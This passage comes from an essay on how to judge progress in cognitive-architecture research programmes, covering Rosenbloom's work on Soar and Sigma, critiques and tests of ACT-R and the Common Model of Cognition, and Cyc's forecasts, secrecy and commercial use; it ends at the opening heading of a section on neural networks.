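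Then he tied chunking to impasses, the points where the system lacks the knowledge to make a decision. When it reaches one, it solves the problem and builds a rule from the solution, so the impasse determines when and what it learns. The idea became central to his 1983 thesis and then to Soar.

### Why Rosenbloom left Soar

No experiment led Rosenbloom to leave Soar. By the late 1990s he was ambivalent about the military work and spent hours playing solitaire. During a sabbatical he tried to model emotions in Soar but produced only what he calls a bit of a model of frustration. He could not find a way to improve Soar while keeping it simple and elegant. Newell, who died in 1992, had set the big early problems, and Rosenbloom now suspects he left partly because he was not yet able to set problems of that size himself.

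Laird got past the same dead end by dropping the rule that Soar should have at most one module for each major capability. A funder who asked the two founders around 2000 whether Soar could still progress might have got opposite but honest answers, because the answer depended on which commitments each thought the programme had to keep.

Rosenbloom spent about a decade away from cognitive architectures before he started Sigma. He built it on graphical models, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Lebiere (2025), in *Special Issue on the Exploration of Cognitive Architectures*, takes the move from Soar to Sigma as a lesson in staying committed to a problem without getting too committed to one solution. Lebiere is a close collaborator of both men, and his reading seems about half right, because Rosenbloom gave up Soar but kept the demand for elegance that had left him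 with no way to develop it further.

Sigma's one learning mechanism supports several kinds of learning, and Rosenbloom's group added neural networks without a separate module for them. But Sigma lacks chunking, Soar's way of learning new rules from experience. Rosenbloom told MIRI around 2013 that work on chunking for Sigma was under way. In his memoir he reports that many attempts have failed and that chunking became a major obstacle. He attributes this to the same stubbornness that had served him well as a student.

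### Could anyone have told the two spells apart?

The obvious signs would have misled a reviewer. As a student, Rosenbloom had only a board-game program to show for a year. In the Sigma years he was a professor with fairly stable army funding and a steady supply of papers on speech, emotion and neural networks. His confidence would not have helped the reviewer, because he was equally unwilling to give up both times. The length of the delay would have helped only once the second spell had lasted much longer than the first.

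It might have been more useful to ask how much of the problem he had already solved. In the first spell, he could already compile several steps into one rule but did not yet know when to do it. In Sigma, he could not work out how to compile experience at all. He also tried a narrower version of the problem, in which chunking would produce only rules, and that failed too. A reviewer could have asked at the time which part worked, what the smallest unsolved part was, and whether the latest attempt had made that part any smaller.

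Soar may also have offered a clue that chunking would be difficult in Sigma, although its success in Soar must have made it look achievable. Laird notes that Soar does not use chunking when numerical preferences decide what to do, because chunking needs reasoning that gives the same result every time. Sigma uses numerical preferences throughout. Rosenbloom doesn't give this as the reason for his trouble with chunking, and it may not be the main one. But when a team moves a method to a new foundation, it is worth checking whether the method depended on something in the old one.

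These signs come from two episodes in Rosenbloom's career, and he divided the first into an easy part and a hard part only after he knew the answer. No one has shown that chunking in Sigma is impossible, and he mentions a student's reformulation of the architecture that may yet support it. Persisting also put less at risk the second time, because the rest of Sigma kept developing while chunking was stuck, whereas his whole thesis had depended on chunking in the first episode. At the end of the memoir, he advises researchers to pursue an ambitious hypothesis as far as it will go and to abandon one that clearly no longer has promise. He does not explain how a student in the eleventh month without progress could tell which advice applies.

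## Do ACT-R's many successful models add up to progress?

ACT-R's record looks much better than Soar's. ACT-R is a theory of how people think, so researchers can compare its models with human performance, and they have done so on many tasks. A typical paper reports an experiment, describes an ACT-R model of the task, and shows a graph on which the model's results nearly match the participants'. Many such graphs are good evidence of progress if the models all belong to one theory and that theory could have failed to match the results, but critics of ACT-R have doubted both conditions.

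### How ACT-R retrieves a fact

*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes ACT-R as a set of modules that work in parallel. One handles vision, one controls the hands, one stores facts and one keeps track of the current goal. Each module has a buffer that holds one chunk, which in ACT-R is a piece of knowledge such as 3 + 4 = 7. (In Soar, chunking produces rules.) ACT-R's rules respond only to the contents of the buffers, so a model may store thousands of facts but can use only the one it has just retrieved. When several rules match, ACT-R fires just one, usually the one with the best estimated balance between the chance of reaching the goal and the time needed. Each firing takes about 50 milliseconds.

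The speed of a retrieval depends on the fact's activation, A:

A = B + W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …

B is the base level, which rises whenever the model uses the fact and decays in between. The other terms come from the context. Each item the model is attending to, such as a word in a question, gets a share of attention, W, and S is the strength of the link between that item and the fact. The link weakens as the item's fan, the number of facts connected to it, grows. In the experiment below, S = 1.5 − ln(fan). The retrieval then takes F × e^(−A), where F is a constant that converts activation into time.

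In that experiment, people practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Some characters and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. Suppose somebody has seen the hippie sentence four times, and neither the hippie nor the park appears in any other sentence.

1. The base level is about half the natural logarithm of the number of exposures, so B = 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.69.
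2. "Hippie", "in" and "park" each get a third of the attention. "Hippie" and "park" have a fan of 1, and ln 1 is 0, so each adds 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5. ("In" adds the same amount to every sentence, so this example leaves it out.)
3. The activation is 0.69 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.69.
4. With F at 890 ms, the retrieval takes 890 × e^(−1.69), or about 164 ms. Reading the words and pressing a key take another 597 ms, for a total of 761 ms.

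If the hippie and the park each appear in three sentences, the activation falls to 0.96 and the total rises to 938 ms. After 16 exposures, the two totals are 679 and 767 ms.

Anderson and colleagues chose the values 890 and 597 to fit the results, so the totals are weaker predictions than the ratios. At ACT-R's usual settings, retrieval should take about 2.1 times as long for the three-sentence items as for the others, however much people practise, and four times the practice should halve the retrieval time for both kinds. The gap between them should therefore shrink but not disappear, as it did over the ten days. The predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986. If practice had removed the gap or left it the same size, that would have been evidence against the equation.

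ACT-R's limit of one rule at a time leads to a bolder prediction. If people have thoroughly practised two tasks that use different senses and muscles, each task should need only one rule. Doing both at once should then delay either task by at most 50 ms, because one rule may have to wait for the other. In one experiment, people took 445 ms to name the pitch of a tone aloud and 279 ms to press a key showing where something had appeared. When they did both together, they took 456 and 283 ms. According to ACT-R, the delays are this small because hearing takes longer than seeing, so the two tasks rarely need the rule system at the same moment.

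ACT-R can't account for no delay at all. In a later analysis, other researchers found some delay even after long practice. They argued that the worst-case delay was most likely 20 to 40 ms, though 50 ms was possible. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that ACT-R might need direct connections between modules that bypass the rules. ACT-R takes a real risk by making predictions precise enough for a 20 ms discrepancy to cause it difficulty.

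### Thirty-five papers and how many theories?

In 2009 Schultheis looked into whether ACT-R's successes belonged to one theory. He reviewed the 35 papers with ACT-R models that the project's website listed for 2007 and 2008. In 17 of them, the researchers had considerably changed the protective belt, for example by altering or adding a module. Researchers also switched parts of the theory on and off. Some models learned new rules and some didn't, and only some used the base-level learning in the hippie example. ACT-R 6.0, the version current at the time, also had about 50 parameters, with general advice on how to set only a few.

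New versions of ACT-R made the successes even harder to add up. Between versions 5 and 6, the developers considerably changed the formula for choosing between rules. To show that the new version explained at least as much as the old one, researchers would have had to rebuild the old models in it, and they rarely did. Some of the papers from 2008 still used version 4 or 5. Schultheis concluded that nobody could tell whether ACT-R was progressing or degenerating.

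Lakatos expected researchers to change the protective belt, so the count of 17 is not damning in itself. It becomes a problem if nobody merges the changes, because then at most 18 of the 35 fits support the standard theory, and each of the others may support only its own variant. Schultheis's review covers only two years, and he alone decided which changes were considerable. Another reader might have counted 12 or 20, though even 12 would be a lot for a theory that is supposed to be unified.

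ACT-R's developers had already dealt with part of this problem. By 2004 they were using the same memory decay rate across a wide range of tasks. Two other memory parameters still varied a great deal between models, but the developers had found a formula linking them, which left modellers less freedom to adjust them. The programme still lacked a regular check on the whole collection of models. A group could take twenty published results, fix the parameters in advance, and run the twenty models in the current version of ACT-R. The number of models that still fitted their results would be an outcome measure.

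### Can ACT-R fit anything?

Schultheis also wanted to know what ACT-R could not do, so he built a universal Turing machine in it. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, and a universal one can compute anything any computer can. Each chunk in the fact memory stood for a cell of the tape and recorded its symbol and its two neighbours. The goal buffer held the current cell and the machine's state. For each of the 24 combinations of the machine's four states and six symbols, Schultheis created four rules that together wrote a symbol, requested the next cell, prepared it and moved to it.

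He then built a second universal machine of a different kind, which uses just two counters and works by adding one, subtracting one and jumping between instructions. With the two models, he proved that ACT-R can compute every computable function in more than one way. Universal machines vary widely in how long they take over the same calculation, so a modeller can make ACT-R do the same thing at many speeds, including speeds at which no person could do it.

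An ACT-R model can match human data without explaining it. Suppose people take longer over task A than task B, and a modeller writes a model that does the same. If she could just as easily have written one that took longer over B, her model doesn't explain why people find A slower. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler argued more generally that a close fit doesn't show how much the theory cannot fit, how firmly the data rule out other results, or how likely other results were. Readers need all three to judge how much the fit should impress them.

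Newell had given one reply in 1980, arguing that any system with human-level intelligence must be computationally universal. This is plausible, since people can follow any set of instructions given enough paper and patience. Schultheis answered that a theory of the mind should then be universal in the same way people are, and work at the same speed.

ACT-R users might also object that no sensible modeller would write such models, because they violate the spirit of the architecture. Schultheis pointed out that nobody had defined that spirit, and that the architecture itself should constrain what modellers can write. The objection is stronger against his counter machine, whose rules use ordinary program code for the arithmetic. But his Turing machine stores facts and fires rules in the normal way, with nearly every parameter at its default value.

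In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues, including ACT-R's co-developer Christian Lebiere, insist that ACT-R and Soar do rule things out. They say no serious theory of this kind allows memories of events to become more available as time passes, or lets people remember long lists of words better than short ones. This is hard to reconcile with Schultheis's proof unless the prohibitions come from the equations for memory and learning, while the freedom lies in the rules that modellers write. A modeller could presumably make long lists easier to remember by writing strange enough rules.

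In 2004, Anderson and colleagues wrote that hand-written rules amount to degrees of freedom, which modellers could eliminate by specifying how a model learns its rules. ACT-R does this through production compilation, which merges two rules that fire in succession into one. Anderson and colleagues tried it on a task in which people identify aircraft on a radar screen. The model started with the task's instructions stored as facts and gradually built its own rules. At first it took 1,738 ms between pressing two particular keys, much of it spent retrieving instructions and searching the screen. After practice it took 300 ms, the minimum its simulated finger movements allowed. Its overall improvement was reasonably close to that of the human participants.

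This is probably the best answer to Schultheis, because the modeller has much less room to adjust the result, though somebody still has to write the instructions. Fits of this kind also depend on which data the researchers compare. Participants made 51% of their eye movements to places with no useful information, where the model never looked, and Anderson and colleagues left these out of the comparison. That was reasonable, and they reported it openly, but a reader who saw only the graph would think the model explained more than it did.

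Orr and colleagues were criticising Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz's team made it by further training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and it outperformed the specialised models of those tasks. Orr and colleagues complain that Centaur would probably fit any data with a statistical pattern, whether or not people could behave that way. Schultheis had made much the same complaint about ACT-R. Even if they are right, Centaur's results mean that ACT-R's researchers can no longer rely on accurate predictions alone. They have to show that their mechanisms explain something a flexible statistical model doesn't.

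### Brain scans and algebra lessons

Some of ACT-R's best evidence by Lakatos's standard comes from brain imaging, because its core, designed in 1976, was not meant to explain blood flow. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned an artificial form of algebra over five days and had their brains scanned on the first and last days. The problems took zero, one or two steps to solve. The researchers used an ACT-R model of the task to work out when each buffer was busy. They matched three buffers to brain regions and assumed that a region's signal would rise while its buffer was in use.

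- The prefrontal region, matched to fact retrieval, should not respond to problems with no steps, because these need no retrievals. It should respond more as the steps increase, and less after practice, because practice cuts a retrieval from 650 to 334 ms.
- The parietal region, matched to the mental image of the equation, should also respond more as the steps increase, but practice should make little difference.
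- The motor region should show the same response every time, shifted to whenever the person starts pressing keys.

All three regions behaved this way. The researchers fitted the shape of the signal separately for each region, but the model fixed the order in which the signals peaked and their relative sizes. They had also chosen the regions based on their own earlier studies, so the finding partly repeated earlier results.

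A fourth region, the basal ganglia, did not behave as expected. Anderson and colleagues think that this group of structures deep in the brain selects ACT-R's rules. Since rules fire at a steady rate whether or not there is a problem on the screen, the basal ganglia should have shown no extra response to a problem. They did show one on the first day, but not on the fifth. The researchers wrote that they had no theory of why, though they suspected that the region was especially active while people learned new rules. An evaluator should credit them for reporting this failure alongside their successes.

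The theory also had a practical use in schools. Anderson's group built tutoring programs on the idea that a skill is a set of rules. An algebra tutor contains the rules a good student would use and those behind common mistakes. It matches each step a student takes to one of these rules, offers help when the step is a mistake, and estimates which rules the student has mastered so it can set practice on the others. In 1997 Kenneth Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues reported a trial in Pittsburgh high schools. Classes using the tutor and a new curriculum scored 15% higher than comparison classes on standardised tests, and 100% higher on tests of the skills the curriculum emphasised.

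A larger randomised trial by the RAND Corporation, led by John Pane, covered 147 schools in seven states. It found no effect in the first year. In the second year, high-school students gained about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. That is a worthwhile gain, and few theories of the mind have been tested this way. But the schools adopted a whole curriculum with its own textbook, so the trial can't separate the theory's contribution from the effect of better lessons. It also didn't test the activation equation or the 50 ms cycle. The tutors are good evidence that dividing a skill into rules is useful for teaching, but only weak evidence for the rest of ACT-R.

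The ACT-R group also ran a summer school at Carnegie Mellon University that taught outsiders to build models. This is a good sign, because outsiders can find faults that the founders miss and can continue the work without the founders. The school probably also added to the problem Schultheis found, since more modellers will produce more variants unless somebody combines them.

### The Common Model of Cognition

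In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom, who between them had helped build Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, announced that their architectures had converged. They called the shared architecture the Standard Model of the Mind, after the theory in particle physics, and later renamed it the Common Model of Cognition. A central working memory connects to perception, action, and separate long-term memories for skills and facts. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes the model as an evolving consensus with sixteen further assumptions about how the parts work. The model includes only what its contributors agree is necessary, and it doesn't have to run as a program.

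In *Empirical Evidence from Neuroimaging Data for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Stocco, Laird and colleagues (2018) ran a preliminary test of the Common Model. They matched its five parts to brain regions and used brain scans from 103 people doing four tasks to estimate how activity in each region influenced the others. The Common Model explained the data better than two rivals in all four tasks. One rival connected every region to every other. The second kept the Common Model's layout but connected the skill memory directly to working memory, instead of letting it control what reached working memory from elsewhere.

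Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, ran a harder test, with 168 people lying in a scanner with no task to do. This time the Common Model had six rivals and beat them all, including one with the skill memory at the centre, which came from a proposal by ACT-R's own founder. The reported odds for the Common Model over each rival were above 10^250 to 1. That number multiplies the evidence from all 168 people, and if they contributed equally, the odds are about 31 to 1 per person. A separate analysis, which allowed different designs to suit different people, gave a 96.4% probability that the Common Model was the best fit for more people than any rival.

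These results are encouraging but narrower than they sound. The method can only rank the designs researchers give it, and all six rivals used the same five parts, so the test could not have shown that the parts were wrong. The design also seems to have changed between the tests. The equation Sibert and colleagues fitted has only direct connections between regions, which makes their version look closer to the rival that lost in 2018. Researchers have since inferred a network from task data without starting from anyone's design. They recovered many of the Common Model's connections but also found signs of others, probably related to memory for past events.

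The builders are still extending the model. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, would add two modules, one for emotion and one for assessing the mind's own state. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, deal with reasoning about one's own thinking and would manage it without new modules. They propose three changes:

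- Every module reports on its own state, for example that a word it has retrieved is rare but feels familiar.
- A separate memory stores past episodes, so that an agent can go back over what it did.
- Working memory can hold imagined situations, with some mark that stops the agent from confusing them with the real one.

The proposal illustrates the idea with three examples but doesn't test it against data. In one, a Wordle player thinks of "tripe", notices that it is rare yet familiar, and concludes that it has probably been an answer before. Soar already has some version of all three features, while ACT-R has no separate episodic memory and no built-in way to represent imagined situations. For now, the proposal is more a plan to make ACT-R like Soar than a point on which the projects had already converged.

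### Does agreement count as independent evidence?

The convergence is stronger evidence the more independently the projects reached it. Suppose each of three teams is four times as likely to adopt a design if it is right as if it is wrong. If the teams work independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that the design is right by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. If two of them copied the third, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 4.

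The three projects were far from independent. Rosenbloom helped found Soar before he built Sigma. Anderson and colleagues open their account of ACT-R with Newell's argument for unified theories. Soar now uses base-level activation, which Laird notes was originally defined in ACT. The builders also decided what went into the Common Model and left out what they disagreed on, which makes their agreement less impressive than it first sounds. Laird thinks the most fundamental difference between ACT-R and Soar may be in working memory, which ACT-R restricts to a few buffers and Soar leaves unlimited.

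Some of the agreement is stronger evidence than that, because one side resisted it. Soar's developers added a separate memory for facts only after failing to manage without one. Similarly, ACT-R has to learn a rule several times before using it, while Soar uses a new rule at once, but researchers who tried to make Soar learn skills the way people do had to modify it so that it also needed the repetitions. They knew about ACT-R, so this isn't fully independent either, but they made the change to match human data, even though it went against Soar's original design. An evaluator deciding how much weight to give a consensus could start by listing the points on which somebody had to change their mind, and what made them do it.

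## What did Cyc's forecasts and secrecy reveal over forty years?

The developers of Soar and ACT-R published enough for outsiders to find failures and argue about them. Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, published much less about how well his system worked, but he often announced when he expected it to succeed, and anyone can compare those dates with what happened.

### Writing down what everybody knows

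Lenat came to Cyc through two earlier programs. *Cyc*, Liu's critical history of the project from 2025, describes how the first, AM, searched for interesting mathematical concepts. It started with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, rediscovered the prime numbers, and then ran out of interesting things to find. The second, EURISKO, could invent new rules of thumb, but it also ran out of things to find. Lenat concluded that people don't get stuck this way because they can draw analogies from a huge store of everyday knowledge, and that a machine would need the same store.

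*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes the plan for building Cyc, which was meant to fix a weakness of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules. For example, a medical program might have a rule that a patient has a symptom if they say yes when the doctor asks about it. The rule looks fine to us because we already know that patients mishear questions, forget things and lie, but the program lacks that knowledge. Cyc would contain general facts about conversation and memory, such as that a listener has to understand the question, and could work out the exceptions from those.

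The Cyc team saw no shortcut to building its knowledge base. It planned for a small group to first encode about 400 articles of different kinds from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with the common sense a reader needs to understand each one. Then 10 to 50 people would add the other 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying the closest existing entry and editing it. The team estimated that all this would take about 150 person-years, assuming each person encoded one paragraph a day.

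In 1985, learning by reading was only a fallback. A language program might read some of the remaining articles if the team fell behind. By 1990 it was central to the plan, which Lenat compared to priming a pump. People would enter facts by hand until Cyc had enough to make sense of ordinary text. Cyc would then read for itself, and eventually run experiments to discover things nobody had written down.

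The 1985 paper includes a good example of the knowledge involved. Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. Any reader assumes that Wellington had heard the news, although neither statement mentions it. Cyc at first stored its knowledge in frames, which are records with labelled slots, and later moved to a logical language. In a simplified logical notation, the reasoning goes like this:

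1. `reactedTo(Wellington, NapoleonsDeath)`. This comes from the text.
2. `reactedTo(P, E) → awareOf(P, E)`. People react only to events they know about, so Wellington knew about the death.
3. `awareOf(P, E) → witnessed(P, E) or heardOf(P, E)`. He either saw it or heard about it.
4. `witnessed(P, E) → presentAt(P, E)`. Wellington was in Europe, and nobody can be in two places at once, so he did not see it.
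5. `heardOf(Wellington, NapoleonsDeath)`. This is the only possibility left.

Somebody has to enter each of those general rules, and they don't explain why the news would have reached Wellington. To explain that, Lenat's team added facts about fame, curiosity and people's wish to seem important. Fame matters here because we wouldn't expect Wellington to know if Napoleon's barber had died on the island that day.

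It was easy to leave common-sense facts out of Cyc. According to Liu's history, an early version inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. The team had entered that bronze stays bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

### The dates kept moving

Forecast slippage is the amount by which a programme's predicted date of success moves back as time passes. The simplest way to measure it needs two forecasts of the same event. If researchers predict date D₁ in year t₁ and date D₂ in year t₂, then

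slippage rate = (D₂ − D₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

A rate of 0 means the programme is on schedule. At a rate of 1, success stays the same number of years away however long the researchers work. Above 1, success gets further away.

In the table below, the 1985 forecasts come from Lenat and colleagues. Liu collected the others from Lenat's publications and from press reports.

| Forecast made | What would happen | By when | Years remaining |
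|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Main encoding of the encyclopedia finished | 1993 | 8 |
| 1985 | Commercial products based on Cyc | Mid- to late 1990s | About 10 or more |
| 1989 | Nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | About 2000 | 11 |
| 1990 | Cyc has enough knowledge to learn by reading | 1995 | 5 |
| 1995 | Cyc starts to learn by itself, through reading and discovery | Within ten years | Up to 10 |
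| 2001 | 100 million assertions, about as much as a typical person knows | 2007 | 6 |
| 2001 | Cyc has learned everything that people collectively know | 2011 | 10 |
| 2005 | Cyc underlies countless software applications | About 2025 | 20 |
| 2016 | Lenat describes Cyc as essentially done | – | – |

(Liu dates the commercial stage of the 1985 plan from 1993. The plan itself put products a few years later, and only if the project succeeded, which makes the original forecast slightly less rash.)

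The nearest promised date was eight years away in 1985 and six years away in 2001. In two forecasts between those years, it was five and ten years away. The dates for the larger promises stayed about ten years away throughout. So by Lenat's own estimates, sixteen years of work had brought Cyc little closer to its goal.

The promised events differ, though, and finishing an encyclopedia is much easier than knowing everything. Two pairs of forecasts are close enough to compare. Between 1990 and 1995, the forecast date for learning by reading moved from 1995 to as late as 2005, a slippage rate of up to 2. If Lenat privately expected it by 2000, the rate was still 1. Between 1989 and 2005, the forecast date for Cyc being in nearly all software moved from about 2000 to about 2025, a rate of roughly 1.6. The 2025 date is the least reliable of these figures, because it comes from a magazine profile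 that said only that the goal "could easily take another two decades".

Missed dates are fairly weak evidence by themselves. Large projects often run late, and a founder who needs money has a reason to sound hopeful. In 1995 an evaluator would have seen only one clearly missed date, which could have been bad luck.

The 2001 forecast was easier to doubt at the time. Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions, up from about a million in 1995. To reach 100 million by 2007, it would have had to double every year, after growing by about half in the previous six years. Lenat expected internet volunteers to make up the difference, entering 10 million assertions in 2002 alone, but this method had no track record. Over its history, Cyc doubled about every six years.

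In 1991 a journalist reported Lenat's hope that at about 10 million facts, Cyc would pick up new knowledge more readily by reading than from people. By 2015 it had about 15 million assertions and Lenat called the pump 95% primed, but it still was not learning that way. This seems worse than a missed deadline. A late project may just be short of staff, but here the team had supplied the facts that were supposed to be missing, and the expected effect did not follow. The two counts are only roughly comparable, because the project changed its language and what it counted.

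### Conditions for failure that nobody could trigger

The 1985 plan was more careful than the later forecasts. It listed eight goals, most with a measure of success and a note on what the team would do if the goal was not met. One goal was to encode an example of each of the 400 kinds of article. If that was not within reach after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". Another concerned the number of new common-sense concepts each article required, which was in the dozens in 1985. The team expected this number to fall to about 0.1 after the first few thousand articles, and said that if it did not fall, that would itself be an interesting finding about common sense.

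These were good tests, but they depended on encoding articles. Within a few years the team decided to focus Cyc on what encyclopedias leave out because their writers assume readers already know it. Around 1990 the team also rewrote much of the knowledge base in the new language. Both changes were probably sensible, but the tests lapsed when the team stopped encoding articles, and later progress reports mostly counted concepts and assertions.

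The eighth goal was to connect Cyc to other AI programs and measure whether they improved. This was the most important test because it checked whether Cyc's knowledge served its purpose. If the programs did not improve, the plan's first suggestion was that the team might have to wait until Cyc approached its final size. A disappointing result at any size could then be a reason to make Cyc bigger. The plan needed a numerical limit, such as the size by which some improvement had to appear.

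### What went in and what came out

The project's input measures are impressive. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported 100 person-years of work, about 100,000 concepts and about a million axioms entered by hand. A 1990 paper, also called *Cyc*, had set the target at around 100 million axioms. Liu's totals for the whole project are about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour was about 13 times the 1985 estimate, though for a much larger goal, and the number of assertions was still under a third of the 1990 target.

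Liu's estimates of the cost per fact come closer to testing the pump, the idea that each fact would make the next one easier to add. If that were happening, the cost should have fallen a great deal. Liu estimates that it fell from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. This sevenfold fall might mean that the pump was starting to work, but it might also mean that staff had become more practised, or that a company's written business rules are easier to encode than common sense. The estimates are rough in any case, because even 30 million assertions at $5 each would come to only $150 million.

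A better outcome measure would be the share of new knowledge that Cyc added without human help. Lenat reported in his 2023 paper with Gary Marcus that people still checked each axiom by hand before it entered Cyc. Translating English into Cyc's language was the main obstacle. Liu cites a 2006 system that combined several translation methods and produced correct sentences about half the time.

Public tests could have settled some of this. Lenat often brought up the Winograd schema challenge, in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councillors. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Grammar can't distinguish the two cases, so the challenge looks ideal for a system built on common sense. But Liu found no published score for Cyc on this or any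 other public benchmark.

Supporters of symbolic AI outside the project had the same trouble judging Cyc. Liu quotes a 2015 article in which two of them, Marcus and Ernest Davis, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Some organisations had evaluated it privately. Davis wrote the following year that, when asked what interesting thing had been done with Cyc, a person was "largely at a loss for an answer".

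Cyc did have paying users. It supported a database on terrorism for the US government. Lenat told a meeting in 2018 that his company was "the last surviving large expert system company". MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart procedure, and the system was meant to find the right patients and explain why it chose each one.

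The clinic is probably the best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful. In a 2019 talk, Lenat said that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions used in answering queries were already there. If that is right, the clinic got a lot of knowledge without paying anyone to write it. But the figures are Lenat's own, and there was no baseline, so a simpler system with the same 120,000 medical assertions might have answered nearly as many queries. Users also typed in restricted English and picked the intended meaning from on-screen suggestions, so the application avoided the problem of understanding unrestricted English, which was holding Cyc back.

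Former employees have raised the same doubt anonymously online. One suspected that some customers would have done better with custom software, and that programmers under deadline often hand-coded answers that Lenat believed Cyc had derived from general principles. Liu treats these accounts as unverified, and they deserve only a little weight, but a comparison with a simpler system would have settled the doubt.

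### How steady income kept judgement away

For its first ten years, Cyc was backed by a research consortium that large American companies had set up in response to Japanese competition. In 1995 the group became a company, Cycorp, owned almost entirely by its employees. By 2005 it was profitable and had no debt, with about half its revenue coming from the US government and half from businesses. Liu thinks all its income has been commercial since about 2016.

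This was an achievement, and it meant that Lenat had to persuade customers that Cyc could solve their problems, but never had to persuade a panel of other scientists that it was getting closer to general intelligence. A bank that wants its databases connected has no reason to ask whether the system will ever learn by reading. Lenat recognised this drawback, and said in 2005 that maybe half the funding pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go. Cycorp also had only one project, so giving up on it would have meant closing the company or admitting that it was an ordinary software firm.

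Research papers might still have let outsiders judge the work, but most later ones described ways to get knowledge into Cyc, and few described what it did with that knowledge. In 2001 Cycorp planned to move everything gradually into a free public version, OpenCyc. It released only part of the knowledge base, issued the last version in 2012 and withdrew it in 2017, saying that people were confusing OpenCyc with the full Cyc. A fuller version for researchers disappeared around 2019. Between 2014 and 2016 Cycorp also took most of its tutorials and reference material off the web.

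Liu attributes this mainly to the company's turn towards commercial work. That is plausible, since few firms give away their main product and some of the contracts were military. But Lenat was already reluctant to share code before Cycorp existed. In 1984 two critics complained that they couldn't tell from his thesis which parts of AM produced its discoveries. Lenat conceded that he should have provided the code, but he never released it.

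Secrecy made Cyc's failure less useful, though as far as anyone can tell it didn't cause it. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues accepted that they might fail in some ways, but expected to learn "powerful new lessons about building large intelligent programs". Insiders may well have learned them, but without access to the system, outsiders can't find out whether the obstacle was the logic, the translation from English or the idea of entering common sense by hand. A team that wanted to try again would have to repeat much of the work. Alignment groups that keep their results private for safety reasons run a similar risk.

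### The case for Cyc

Lenat did not think he had failed. He said the project had met about 150 technical obstacles and overcome them all by 1990, leaving mostly the hard work of adding knowledge. In 2016 he talked about "the doneness of Cyc" and explained that most of what was left to add belonged to particular fields such as finance or cancer medicine. That reasonably describes a finished foundation for expert systems, but it is much harder to reconcile with the older promise that a finished Cyc would learn for itself.

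Some of Cyc's engineering was real progress, because a system that can search millions of assertions and show its reasoning is worth having even if it never learns to read. In *Douglas Lenat*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat separated two problems: how a machine can draw the conclusions a person would, and how it can do so quickly enough. Formal logic had largely dealt with the first. Cyc eventually addressed the second with more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, each fast on a narrow kind of problem. The team turned off the most general one in 2010 after finding that Cyc ran faster without it.

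By the end of his life, Lenat hoped that language models could translate English into Cyc's logic. Liu objects that this undermines Lenat's own argument, since he had always maintained that nobody can understand English without common sense and that neural networks have none. If a network can translate accurately, it must already have much of what Cyc was supposed to supply. This is a strong objection to the original plan, but it leaves room for a smaller one in which a language model supplies the knowledge and a logical system checks its reasoning, because a model could translate well and still make mistakes in a long argument.

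Cyc's $200 million cost averages $5 million a year over forty years, which is not much for a serious attempt at general intelligence, and customers paid a good part of it. A funder could reasonably have backed Cyc in 1984, when nobody had a better way to give a machine common sense. The case for continuing was weaker in 2001, when the pump was six years late and the new plan depended on volunteers who had not yet joined.

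The best recent defence comes from Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, which grew out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers. They quote Lenat, who asked in 1995 how far a user would get with something simpler that lacked everyday common sense, and answered, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically." Thirty years later, they write, researchers have not conclusively settled it. Language models contain enormous amounts of knowledge, but mostly in a form that people can't inspect, and it is hard to guarantee how a model will use it. Robot builders still write much of the everyday knowledge their machines need from scratch for each project.

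Two of the paper's many co-authors, Michael Witbrock and Blake Shepard, also co-wrote a 2010 paper with Lenat that appears in Cycorp's publication list, so the defence isn't wholly independent. Chaudhri and colleagues still acknowledge that other methods, including neural networks, have made great progress on many of Cyc's original tasks, such as translation and understanding speech. One of their arguments for hand-written rules, that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic, already looks out of date.

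They also defend Cyc's goal more than its record. They note that the project continues, but say that restricted access did little to help an open community form. (When Liu wrote to Cycorp to ask who led it, how big the knowledge base was and whether it had any benchmark results, nobody replied.) They want to build an open collection of knowledge modules that others can use, check and extend. They would judge the modules by whether people other than their creators adopt them, and whether programs perform better with the knowledge than without it. Lenat's team had proposed the second test in 1985.

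## Would the same signs have condemned neural networks?

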